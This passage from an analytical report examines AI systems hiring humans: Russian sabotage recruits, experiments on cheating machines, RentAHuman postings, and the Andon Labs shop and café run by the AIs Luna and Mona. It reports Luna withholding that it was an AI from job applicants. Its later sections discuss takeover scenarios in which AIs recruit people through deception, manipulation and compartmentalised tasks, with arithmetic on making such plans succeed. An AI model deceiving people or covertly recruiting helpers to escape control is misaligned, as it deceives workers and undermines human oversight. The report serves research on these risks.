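About 95 percent of these people had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and money was their main motive. Recruiters often started them on simple jobs for very small sums, then offered more money for more serious jobs. Most people who travelled to another country for a job received a few hundred euros. Committed supporters of Russia often received several thousand, arguably because they were willing to carry out more sophisticated attacks.

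It is hard to tell how much of this commitment was real. ICCT counts Earl's group among the believers, but the judge thought his support for Russia might have been role play and found that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". An employer reading his messages would have had the same difficulty and less evidence.

Several attempts failed. In 2024, two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn military equipment but could not set it alight. After an attempt to burn a house also failed, the handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist chat group for setting fire to it, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there.

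Still, *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, an article about the dataset's first edition, reports that 89 of the 110 incidents then known were carried out and 21 were foiled. But a fire can count as carried out even if it did less damage than the employer wanted. The dataset also misses recruits who accepted a job and never attempted it, or who took an advance and disappeared.

The data cannot show what share of workers get caught, because researchers usually learn about a worker after somebody has identified him. In 2025, German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts but rarely identified the people responsible. Some of those attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia. A second dataset, described in ACLED's *Testing the waters* (2025), labels events "suspected Russian activity", but the label does not attribute them to Russia.

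Court cases give the most detail about pay and mistakes, but they over-represent failures. Police are more likely to find a man who leaves his knife behind than one who doesn't, and a worker who was paid in full has less reason to complain about pay in messages. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its update, 29 happened before the summer of 2025 but were missing from its first version, often because investigations took so long to become public.

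### What a state adds

A state can achieve more with hired strangers than most anonymous employers could. Its handlers work from places where European police cannot arrest them, and it can keep recruiting after many failures. It can also offer rewards other than money. ICCT describes several men who were wanted or had been convicted in Russia, disappeared from its wanted lists and later turned up in Europe as saboteurs.

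Not all the recruits were strangers to their recruiters. Some Ukrainian refugees were contacted by people they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence. A man accused of planning attacks in Germany had stayed in touch with his former militia commander. About 90 percent of the people in the dataset acted with at least one other person, and friends were important in recruiting the youngest.

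The jobs also suited an absent employer. Setting a fire takes little skill, and the employer can confirm it for free from news reports. The Leyton fire caused about £1.3 million of damage, roughly 300 times what Earl said he received, so an employer seeking destruction could afford many failed attempts. Forwarding a parcel is also easy, and the delivery firm records its progress.

These methods would be less useful to an employer that wanted something built or looked after. It would have to pay for materials that a worker might steal, and bad work could cost it more than the worker's fee. It would also need some of the same people to come back, and those it had failed to pay would be hard to rehire.

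## How have people behaved when an AI system was the employer?

Many people work harder than their pay or the threat of dismissal can explain. An anonymous employer has few other ways to motivate people, so it would benefit a good deal from this goodwill. But workers may feel less of it towards a machine.

### Gift exchange

George Akerlof argued in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* (1982) that employers and workers often give each other more than they have to. His main example was a group of young women who recorded customers' payments at an American utility company. The company expected 300 entries an hour and the women averaged 353, although the faster ones earned no more than the slower ones. Akerlof thought the company paid well and was lenient with slower workers, and that the group worked harder in return.

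In *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?* (1993), Ernst Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl set up a laboratory labour market with more workers than jobs, where employers and workers never learned whom they had dealt with. An employer offered a wage, and the worker who accepted it then chose an effort between 0.1 and 1, with higher effort costing him more. Employers could have filled every job at a wage of about 30, but they offered 72 on average. Workers responded with an average effort of 0.4, although they could have chosen 0.1 without penalty.

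An anonymous employer can use this kind of gift because a worker paid in advance doesn't need to trust anyone. Suppose the employer in the base example pays $50 before the job and promises no bonus. This covers the $40 cost of effort and leaves $10 as a gift. A selfish worker shirks, so his work is worth $120 on average, while a grateful one makes the effort and his work is worth $240. If three workers in four are grateful, the employer does at least as well as with a trusted $100 bonus.

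If workers wouldn't believe the promise of a bonus, the employer can instead promise nothing and keep $120 from careless work. Compared with that, a gift is worth paying even if only 42 percent of workers reciprocate. With a gift, the employer also doesn't have to find out whether the job succeeded.

This kind of gratitude can wear off quickly. In *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006), Uri Gneezy and John List hired students for six hours of data entry at a library. They paid some the advertised $12 an hour and surprised the others with $20. The better-paid students entered about a quarter more books in the first 90 minutes, but there was no clear difference after that. In a second experiment, a surprise raise made door-to-door fundraisers more successful before lunch but not after it. Both experiments were small, with 19 people in the library and 23 raising money. Gneezy and List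 calculated that they would have got more for their budget by paying the normal wage.

Later evidence from online work is more encouraging. Duncan Gilchrist, Michael Luca and Deepak Malhotra hired 266 people through the freelance site oDesk for *When 3+1 > 4* (2016). People hired at $4 an hour did no more work than people hired at $3. Those hired at $3 and then given an unexpected extra dollar did more than either group, and kept it up for the whole job. An employer should therefore advertise an ordinary wage and add an unexpected raise after hiring. Many online tasks take only a few minutes, so workers may finish before their gratitude fades.

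Workers also seem to respond to the effort an employer puts into a gift. In *The Currency of Reciprocity* (2012), Sebastian Kube, Michel Maréchal and Clemens Puppe gave some library workers a wrapped thermos flask and others its value in cash. The flask raised output by about 25 percent, while the cash had little effect. Cash also raised output when the employer had folded the banknote into an origami shirt. An AI system can write a friendly message or choose a present in seconds, so a worker who knows this may be less touched by either.

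### Cheating a machine

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022) reports two experiments in which Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal gave 866 people a chance to cheat. Participants tossed a coin in private and earned more money if they reported favourable results. They cheated about three times as much when reporting to a machine as when reporting to a person. Giving the machine human features did not change how much they cheated.

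Suppose that workers who report to a person pass off 10 percent of their failures as successes, while those who report to a machine pass off 30 percent. In the base example, the bonus needed to get effort rises from $111 to $143, and the amount the employer keeps falls from $149 to $117. The employer would then do slightly better by promising no bonus and accepting careless work. Nobody knows what the shares would be in a real job.

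Cohn and colleagues also let some participants choose whether to report to a person or a machine, and dishonest participants tended to choose the machine. This creates adverse selection for an AI employer, because an offer that openly comes from a machine may attract the people most inclined to cheat.

Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found something similar in *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021). They had people play several games with either another person or an AI system. In one type of game, both players do well if they cooperate, but each can do better by cheating a partner who cooperates. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they took advantage of it more often.

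This would make gifts less effective. If half of all workers reciprocate a $50 gift from a human employer, the employer keeps $130 from an average job. If only 35 percent reciprocate the same gift from an AI, the AI keeps $112, less than the $120 it would keep by offering no gift.

In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues compared how participants in the United States and Japan treated human and AI partners. The Americans exploited AI partners more than human ones, while the Japanese treated the two much the same.

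People have also exploited AI systems that ran small businesses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let a system called Claudius run a vending machine in its office. Staff goaded it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s office went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Someone who depends on an AI for wages has more to lose than these customers, who knew they were taking part in a test and probably tricked the machines partly for fun.

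Field experiments at ordinary companies give a more mixed picture. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bing Bai and colleagues studied warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba. Some workers received their lists of goods to collect from a machine and others from a person, though the same rule assigned the lists in both cases. Those given lists by the machine thought the process was fairer and worked 16 to 18 percent faster. A machine's lack of favouritism may matter more to workers than its lack of feelings.

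Siliang Tong and colleagues found in *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (2021) that feedback written by an AI improved employees' performance, but telling employees that an AI had written it reduced their performance. The companies in both experiments had human managers and paid their staff as usual, so neither experiment shows how people would treat an AI employer.

### Job postings on RentAHuman

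Workers on RentAHuman, the website where AI agents hire people, usually could not tell whether an employer was an AI, so they could not treat it differently for being one. The site opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job postings publicly visible there on 20 February. They looked mainly for fraud and other abuse, but also recorded prices, applications and the number of places filled.

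The median posting offered $25 per worker, and more than a third offered less than $10. Workers could do over 90% of the jobs remotely, although the site's selling point was that people could act in the physical world for AI. An account called Bubo Dangerson made one of the stranger postings, offering $90 for the design of a robot shell and explaining, "I need a body." The posting received 31 applications.

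Ninety-nine postings (32.7 percent) came through channels meant for software. Of these, 52 used a key that lets a program send instructions to the site, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The site labelled the employer as human on all 99, and on all but three of the rest.

| How the employer posted | Postings | Applications | Applications per 100 views | Share of places filled |
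|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the website | 204 | 21,393 | 5.5 | 1.1% |
| With a program's key | 52 | 4,906 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| Through the Model Context Protocol | 47 | 3,654 | 4.8 | 0.3% |

People applied almost as readily to the programmatic postings as to the others. They had no reliable way to tell which was which, so this is not evidence that they don't mind working for an AI.

A programmatic posting can also come from a person who runs a short script or tells an AI agent exactly what to post. However, an AI agent that operates a web browser would look like a person using the website. AI systems acting alone could therefore have made more or fewer than 99 of the postings.

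Some accounts did show signs of automation. One posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names User, Claude and AnalogLabor. Another employer, GroundAssist, asked people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address. Some of its postings gave the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so a worker who followed the instructions would have sent the answer to their own machine. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign of automation, though a careless programmer could have made the same mistake.

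Many people applied for jobs that looked suspicious. An offer of $15 to open new e-mail and phone-service accounts received 87 applications. An offer of $60 for help with one-time passcodes, which websites send to check that a person logging in is the real account holder, received 79. Applying takes little effort, so the number of applications is a better measure of interest than of willingness to do the work. Some applicants may also have hoped to be paid for doing nothing.

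The postings offered 12,049 places, and few were filled. Mehta and Deshkumar report 295 filled places in one passage, or 2.4 percent, but give a fill rate of 0.8 percent in a table, or about 96 places. They also give two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. The lower one is probably right because it equals the sum of the applications from the three channels. Whichever figures are correct, there were at least 100 applications for every place filled.

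The fill rate may be low partly because the site was new. More than half of the postings were still open, and some employers may have been trying out the site without intending to hire anyone.

### One unpaid test job

To see what happened to a worker, one of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the employer never accepted his application or paid him.

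RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, but this didn't protect the applicant because the employer hadn't hired him. The application alone gave the employer what it needed. Employers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used unpaid trial tasks in much the same way. Escrow would protect such a worker only if the employer had to deposit the money and accept him before he did anything useful.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this happens often, because 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed had no filled places. But employers may also have closed postings by hand after giving up or finding someone elsewhere, and 18 postings tried to move contact or payment off the site. Only the Instagram job directly shows someone working without pay. Even if nine employers in ten paid, one test in ten would still end without payment. The researchers who tested Mechanical Turk needed about 600 tasks to compare good employers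 with bad ones.

It is also unclear who failed to pay. The employer could have been a person who wanted free followers, or a program that never checked the screenshot. The worker went unpaid either way, and he could not find out which it was.

### Hiring at Andon Market

Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, provides much better evidence about what happens after an AI hires someone. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop and gave Luna, an AI system that runs on Claude models, $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom it supervises through chat messages and security cameras.

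The workers had much more protection than an anonymous employer could offer. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, people at the company also arrange the workers' pay when Luna cancels a shift. The shop therefore tests how well an AI supervises people and how they respond, but not whether people would trust an employer they could neither identify nor sue.

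Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna offered some of them a job after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when an applicant asked. When one applicant noticed during an interview that Luna's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Luna explained that disclosing this in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". The coin-tossing experiments give some support to this adverse selection argument. But an applicant who discovers the omission later may wonder what else the employer has left out.

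Luna also hired outside contractors, including painters it found on Yelp. It gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It had first chosen a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because of a problem with an alphabetical menu. The contractors dealt with an AI more directly than the staff did, but they were working at a real address for a company they could have sued.

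### Seventeen late arrivals

One of the people Luna hired arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On a Sunday when nobody else was working, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late.

Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. But the handbook dropped out of the information Luna was working from, and Luna stopped applying the rules. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarises an article in The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

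In an exchange quoted in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, the employee wrote to Luna that they would arrive at 10:45. Luna answered that this was "no problem at all" and that the first hour was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

Luna had the evidence it needed, because the clock showed when the employee arrived, but it failed to connect the late arrivals and act on them.

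Luna's leniency also weakened the threat of dismissal. Suppose arriving late is worth $10 to a worker and losing the job would cost him $500. He will come on time if he thinks the chance of being dismissed for a late arrival is at least one in fifty. After a dozen friendly replies, he could reasonably think the chance was lower. The threat would have been stronger if Luna had kept to its handbook.

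Luna was stricter about problems it could see as they happened. When the employee said they were leaving the shop mid-shift, Luna told them to stop and come back at once. A camera then showed the shop empty with the door open, and Luna reported a "significant performance issue". TechFeed also mentions that the employee bought personal snacks with the company card and ignored instructions.

It is unclear whether the employee behaved this way because his boss was a machine, since human managers also have staff who come in late and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. In *the first human fired by ai* (Pirate Wires, 2026), a colleague described him as unreliable and strange to work with. The employee called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and his boss "a damn near non-entity". He had worked there since the opening and seemed worried that Luna wasn't making money.

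### The dismissal

Andon Labs announced on 14 August that Luna had dismissed the employee, and said it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a person. It acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act.

The logs show how much help Luna needed.

1. A member of Andon Labs' staff asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook.
2. Luna found the handbook and proposed a verbal warning, since it had no record of an earlier formal step.
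3. The staff member told Luna that people had already spoken to the employee about the lateness several times, and asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".
4. Luna recommended dismissal. According to Business Today, it added that the company could instead give the employee one last warning in writing and two weeks to improve.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, accepted it and spoke to the employee.

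The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a founder of the company, admitted to TIME that the request in step 3 was "a leading question". He also thought a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. The Next Web and Ynetnews report that Luna gave escalating warnings and extra training over several months. This seems inconsistent with the log that Mint quotes, in which Luna found no formal warning on file.

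People at Andon Labs had been doing part of Luna's job as manager, in conversations with the employee that Luna had no record of. The employee may have taken these conversations more seriously than anything Luna wrote, or may have concluded from the lack of consequences that nobody was really in charge.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8 at the time and that Andon Labs replayed the case with other AI models. The company concluded that the most advanced models would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. This suggests that better models may be more willing to dismiss people, which would make the threat of dismissal more credible. But Luna's main failing was that it didn't notice the problem without a reminder, and the result doesn't show that better models would have.

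Petersson worries about the opposite problem. He told TIME that companies increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them. A ruthless manager could also lose the goodwill that a lenient one earns. The staff of the utility company Akerlof described did extra work partly because the company did not punish slow workers.

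Andon Market did poorly under lenient management. Its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 after five months, and Petersson attributed part of the loss to how Luna managed people. Luna's other decisions also cost money. It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on sale. According to Slashdot, a reporter from the local news site SFGATE found no customers in the shop in September.

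Workers could do little to make up for Luna's mistakes without authority to act. Two doctors who visited in June wanted to buy mugs, but customers have to order from Luna by phone and it was offline. The employee in the shop could not take their money because nobody had authorised it. The doctors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by e-mail, and the mugs arrived broken. An employer can protect itself from theft by not letting workers take payments, but it then loses sales whenever it is unavailable.

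### The café in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by another AI system, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. People make and serve the coffee, while Mona hires them and orders supplies. According to Fortune, the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

The baristas knew more about running a kitchen than Mona, their AI manager. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas began displaying its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

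The baristas were making fun of Mona, but they were also helping it. No contract covered eggs, and a barista who cared only about following instructions would have had no reason to object. An employer that understands a job badly depends heavily on this kind of help. A bonus can't easily encourage it, because the employer would have to know beforehand which mistakes it was going to make.

Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports one barista's mixed account of working for Mona. He got the job after a 30-minute interview and thought the pay was good, but Mona messaged him throughout the night and did not remember his holiday requests. An AI system can send messages at any hour, and if it doesn't allow for workers' sleep, it may lose the goodwill it gained by paying well.

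Mona chose the salary, but Andon Labs would have intervened if it had been too low. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. Staff in an ordinary business might have worried about their wages at that point, but Andon Labs was covering the cost of the experiment.

Mona also regularly asked the barista to pay for supplies himself. He was in effect lending money to his employer, and he could expect to get it back because the café was backed by a known company that he could take to court. If an anonymous employer had asked him to do the same, he would have had good reason to suspect fraud.

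## How far do these problems limit what an AI could do by hiring people?

Luna and Mona had a company behind them that guaranteed their staff's wages and corrected some of their mistakes. Writers who worry about AI systems hiring people usually imagine one that works for nobody and pays or persuades people to do what it can't.

### The claim and the objection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI far more capable than people, with what he called cognitive superpowers. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. They include manipulating people and quickly generating vast wealth for the AI or its human allies.

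Karnofsky thinks much less would be enough. He assumes AI systems that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. These systems would have no bodies, but they could recruit people to rent servers and hold property for them. He expects them to rely little on wages and more on manipulation, deception, threats, sincere promises and advice on making money, and some of the people who helped would not know what they were helping with.

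According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggest in their book that an AI might start by getting money and paying people to act for it. They point to Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, which asked its audience for money to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. At $80 a job, as in the base example, $50 million would pay for 625,000 jobs. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the book's website, they add that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory.

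If they are right, an AI could have plenty of money and need to hire only a few people, with billions to choose from. It could also give each worker a supervisor who is available around the clock.

The objection is that hired people shirk, cheat and defect, and an employer who can't go to court has few ways to stop them. Each person added to a plan is another who might fail in these ways, and a single worker can ruin a plan that has to stay secret. Russian intelligence services have state funding and long experience of recruiting people, yet the strangers they hired have left evidence behind, failed to light fires and gone to prison.

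Critics have raised broader doubts too. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, argues that he seems to leave out geopolitics and the messiness of real events. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says they leave some questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed. Neither criticism depends on hired workers being unreliable, but simple arithmetic shows how much their unreliability might matter.

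### Ten tasks that must all succeed

Suppose a project has ten essential tasks, each done by a worker who makes an effort and succeeds with probability 0.8, as in the base example. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the project usually fails even though each worker is fairly reliable.

The employer can improve its chances by hiring more than one person for each task. With two workers, both fail only 4 percent of the time, and with three, all fail less than 1 percent of the time.

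| Workers per task | Chance that one task succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 11% | $800 |
| Two | 96% | 66% | $1,600 |
| Three | 99.2% | 92% | $2,400 |

An employer that isn't in a hurry can hire up to three workers one at a time, stopping when one succeeds. This takes an average of 1.24 workers per task and costs about $990 for the same 92 percent chance.

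Larger projects don't require many more workers per task. In a project with a hundred tasks, all of them would succeed about once in five billion attempts with one worker per task, but 97 percent of the time with five.

The calculation assumes that workers fail independently, that the employer can recognise success, and that it can repeat a task after a failure. If these assumptions held, a rich employer could treat unreliable workers as a modest expense.

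Workers often fail for the same reason. Suppose the employer gets one task in ten wrong, perhaps by giving an address that does not exist, so that nobody can do it. Workers succeed at the other tasks eight times in nine, which keeps each worker's overall success rate at 80 percent. Hiring three people per task now gives only a 34 percent chance that all ten tasks succeed, and hiring more people cannot raise it above 35 percent. Hiring people one after another works better, because the first failure may reveal the mistake in time to correct it.

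Extra workers also help little if the employer can't tell which of them succeeded. If it picks one of three results at random for each task, the chance that all ten are good falls back to 11 percent. If each task is a yes-or-no question, the employer can go with the majority answer, which will be right about 90 percent of the time on each question and 33 percent of the time on all ten.

Some tasks allow only one attempt, such as interviewing a witness before he has time to prepare, or moving a fragile antique. If three of the ten tasks are like this, the chance of completing the project is 48 percent, even with three workers on each of the other seven.

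If the project has to stay secret, extra workers also raise the risk that somebody reports the employer. A lawful project does not have this limit. If each worker again has a 2 percent chance of reporting, the chance that somebody does is 18 percent with one worker per task and 45 percent with three. With three, the project succeeds without a report about half the time, and a fourth worker per task would lower that to 44 percent.

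### Which kinds of work can an AI buy safely?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists conditions that make it harder to delegate work. They include hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, workers who are hard to replace and workers who can easily coordinate. Jobs range from having few of these problems to having nearly all of them.

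| Work | Can the employer check it? | How long it lasts | Judgement needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing a shopfront | Quickly | Minutes | Little | Faked pictures |
| Writing software to pass a test | Quickly, but only what the test covers | Days | Some | Code that passes without doing the job |
| Painting window frames | After a winter, and then poorly | Days | Some | Skipped primer |
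| Building a custom machine | By running it | Months | A lot | Hold-up |
| Managing a shop | Slowly, from its records | Years | A lot | Neglect of whatever nobody measures |
| Guarding against a rare disaster | Hardly ever | Years | Little until something happens | Sleeping on the job |

All these jobs can be lawful, but hiring someone for any of them is harder if the work breaks the law. The worker wants extra pay for risking prison, neither side can rely on an ordinary job platform to settle disputes, and the worker could tell the police about the job.

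Lawful work that takes little time and is easy to check avoids most of the problems. One job on RentAHuman was to collect a package from a post office, according to Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs*. The employer can check whether the package reached its destination, so it needs little evidence of effort, and it can hire somebody else if the first worker never turns up. The worker has little to gain by keeping the package unless it is valuable. Because the job is lawful, he has no crime to report, and he risks only an hour's work if the employer doesn't pay. He might not sue even a named employer over so small a sum, so anonymity puts this employer at little disadvantage.

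Workers can go unpaid even for cheap, simple tasks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that RentAHuman pays workers in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, after they finish the work. Gizmodo found that the site's most popular task, holding up a sign to promote an AI company, was a competition. Entrants had to hold up the sign and send in photographs, but the company would pay only the top three, so it would get free advertising from everyone else.

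How much an AI could achieve through piecework depends on how much of a project it can divide into such pieces. It can also buy finished goods. A company that sells machine parts supervises its own machinists and has a reputation to protect, so its customer doesn't need to watch them. The customer pays for that supervision in the price, and may have to pass the company's checks on who is buying.

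Somebody still has to assemble the parts, work out why the machine doesn't run, and maintain it once it does. These jobs need judgement and often time. Suppose nine tasks in a project are simple enough to succeed 99 percent of the time, while the tenth needs an engineer who will work carefully unsupervised and succeeds 40 percent of the time. The whole project then succeeds about 37 percent of the time. Making the easy tasks perfect would raise that only to 40 percent.

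### Workers who do not know the purpose

An AI could also divide work so that nobody it hired knew the purpose. If that purpose was criminal, the workers would generally lack the intent needed for guilt, and under the innocent agent principle the law would instead hold the person who used them responsible. Krook argues that if an AI formed the plan, there may be nobody to convict, because an AI can't have criminal intent in law and its user may not have foreseen what it would do. He calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

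Krook's paper makes a legal argument from hypothetical cases, so it is not evidence that an AI could run such an operation successfully. The parcel forwarders are better evidence that people can work for a criminal employer without realising it, though their job was unusually easy to do and to check.

A worker who doesn't know the aim of the work can't object to it, sell information about it to a rival or demand extra pay for taking part, but he can still do careless work, keep the materials or disappear with an advance.

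The employer also loses the worker's ability to adapt if it doesn't tell him what the task is for. Suppose it asks a man to deliver sandwiches to a hall, and he finds a notice saying the meeting has moved across the road. If he knows the sandwiches are for the meeting, he will probably take them there. If he only has an address, he may leave them at the locked door and photograph them as proof of delivery.

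Krook notes that in heist films, often only the mastermind knows the whole plan, and that the plan almost always goes wrong. The mastermind then has to think of another one. An employer that keeps its workers ignorant of the plan likewise has to do all the replanning. If ignorance lowers each worker's chance of success from 80 to 70 percent, the chance of completing all of ten tasks with one worker each falls from 11 percent to 3 percent. With three workers on each task, it falls from 92 percent to 76 percent at best. The real fall would probably be larger, because some obstacles, such as a locked door, would stop all three workers.

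An AI could replan faster than most human employers, answering every message immediately and telling a worker to look for a notice. But it would have to know that something had changed, and a worker who doesn't know the purpose of the job may not realise that the notice matters. The baristas in Stockholm could correct Mona's order for eggs because they knew what the café served and that it had no stove. Explaining more to workers would make them more useful, but it would also help them work out what they were doing.

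Keeping a worker ignorant of what the job is for does not guarantee that he will stay quiet later. He may learn the purpose from the news or the police, and then he has messages and payment records to hand over.

The law could give workers more reason to find out what a job is for. Krook proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. If a worker thought an odd job carried a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 penalty, he would want about $100 more to do it, or would ask what it was for. The rule would also deter people from doing harmless errands for strangers, so its value would depend on how clearly the law defined the risks it covered.

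### When the AI is the worker

Researchers have written more about the reverse case, in which people delegate work to AI systems. For example, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses principal-agent theory and the law of agency to analyse the problems this creates.

The argument began in 2019 with a warning from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He feared that AI systems would become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit, and that people would gradually lose control of things they care about but can't easily measure.

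Hanson replied that this doesn't fit what economists know about delegation. Their models usually assume perfectly rational workers and still find only modest losses to the employer. He knew of no result showing that smarter workers cause more trouble, other things being equal. He imagined a twelve-year-old king choosing ministers and doubted that more capable ministers would leave the boy worse off. He argued that anyone who thinks AI will be radically different should explain why.

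In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong answered with historical examples of child rulers who were overthrown. Richard III was the protector of the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, now part of Thailand, the ten-year-old King Athitayawong lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find milder betrayals because they study places where strong institutions punish the worst ones. If AI systems became too powerful to punish, Hanson's evidence would no longer apply.

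Armstrong's examples show that betrayal can be total, but not that clever ministers are more likely to commit it. One reader pointed out that it would be more informative to compare how often child and adult rulers were deposed. Another objected to Hanson's side that a model in which everybody is perfectly rational can't show what happens when one party gets smarter.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that existing principal-agent theory gives little evidence for or against fears about AI. After searching widely and talking to contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the worker. Small changes in assumptions can also reverse a model's results. Most models assume that the employer knows every action the worker could take, which rules out the unpleasant surprises that many people fear from AI.

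Carlier and Davidson also distinguished the worker's agency rent from what he does with it later. A bodyguard who saves his ordinary wages to buy a gun and then shoots his employer has collected no unusual rent. They thought rents mattered mainly because AI systems could use them to gain wealth and influence.

They accepted Armstrong's point that most of the theory assumes enforceable contracts, but thought it mattered less while AI systems were about as capable as people, partly because people would stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement. A reader doubted that people would notice soon enough that they could not hold a system to its agreement. Hanson was unimpressed by the general complaint about the theory's assumptions, since critics can make it about any theory.

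Some of this debate still applies when the AI is the employer. Armstrong's point about enforcement becomes more important, because neither side can go to court. An AI whose machines and money are in other people's names is more like Edward V than Richard III, because it depends on protectors who control what it owns and has no institution to punish them if they take it.

The gap in ability between an AI and the people it hires matters less. This version of the problem is more familiar to economists, who have often studied employers or firms that are more sophisticated than the people they deal with. A brilliant employer still has to find out whether the decorator used primer, because it lacks information, not reasoning ability.

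The rents also go to people. In the base example, the worker keeps $40 that the AI would rather keep itself. This makes it harder for an AI employer to grow rich, whereas the rents in Christiano's case would make it easier. But the warning about small changes in assumptions also applies to the examples in this report. They show which conditions make hired work expensive, but they don't provide a single figure for how much an AI would lose.

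### Which costs fall with intelligence or money?

Greater intelligence would probably make it much easier for an AI to instruct and supervise workers. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined superintelligent systems using phones to coach unskilled people through construction work. An employer that could do this would have more people to choose from, and no single worker could demand as much for his skills.

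Whether coaching also reduces the worker's rent depends on whom it helps. Suppose it raises an honest worker's chance of success in the base example from 80 to 95 percent and doesn't change a shirker's. The bonus can then fall from $100 to about $73, and the rent falls from $40 to $29. If coaching also raises the shirker's chance from 40 to 55 percent, the bonus stays at $100 and the rent rises to $55. The employer keeps more in both cases because more jobs succeed.

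Intelligence helps less with checking the work, because even a very clever employer can't learn from a photograph what it doesn't show. If two coats of paint hide the bare wood, the employer needs a sensor, an inspector or a long wait to check what is underneath, and intelligence can only partly reduce the expense or delay.

An AI's intelligence may make its promises as an employer harder to believe. If a worker knows that his employer can invent a company, a history and many satisfied colleagues, he has good reason to doubt all of them. This favours payment in advance, despite the risk to the employer.

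The same problem affects the promises in Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems promise people better treatment once the AIs are in charge. After taking control, the systems would no longer need those people, and no court could enforce the promises. A selfish AI would therefore break its promise, and people would have to judge beforehand whether an AI was honest. Some might help anyway, out of fear, conviction or poor judgement.

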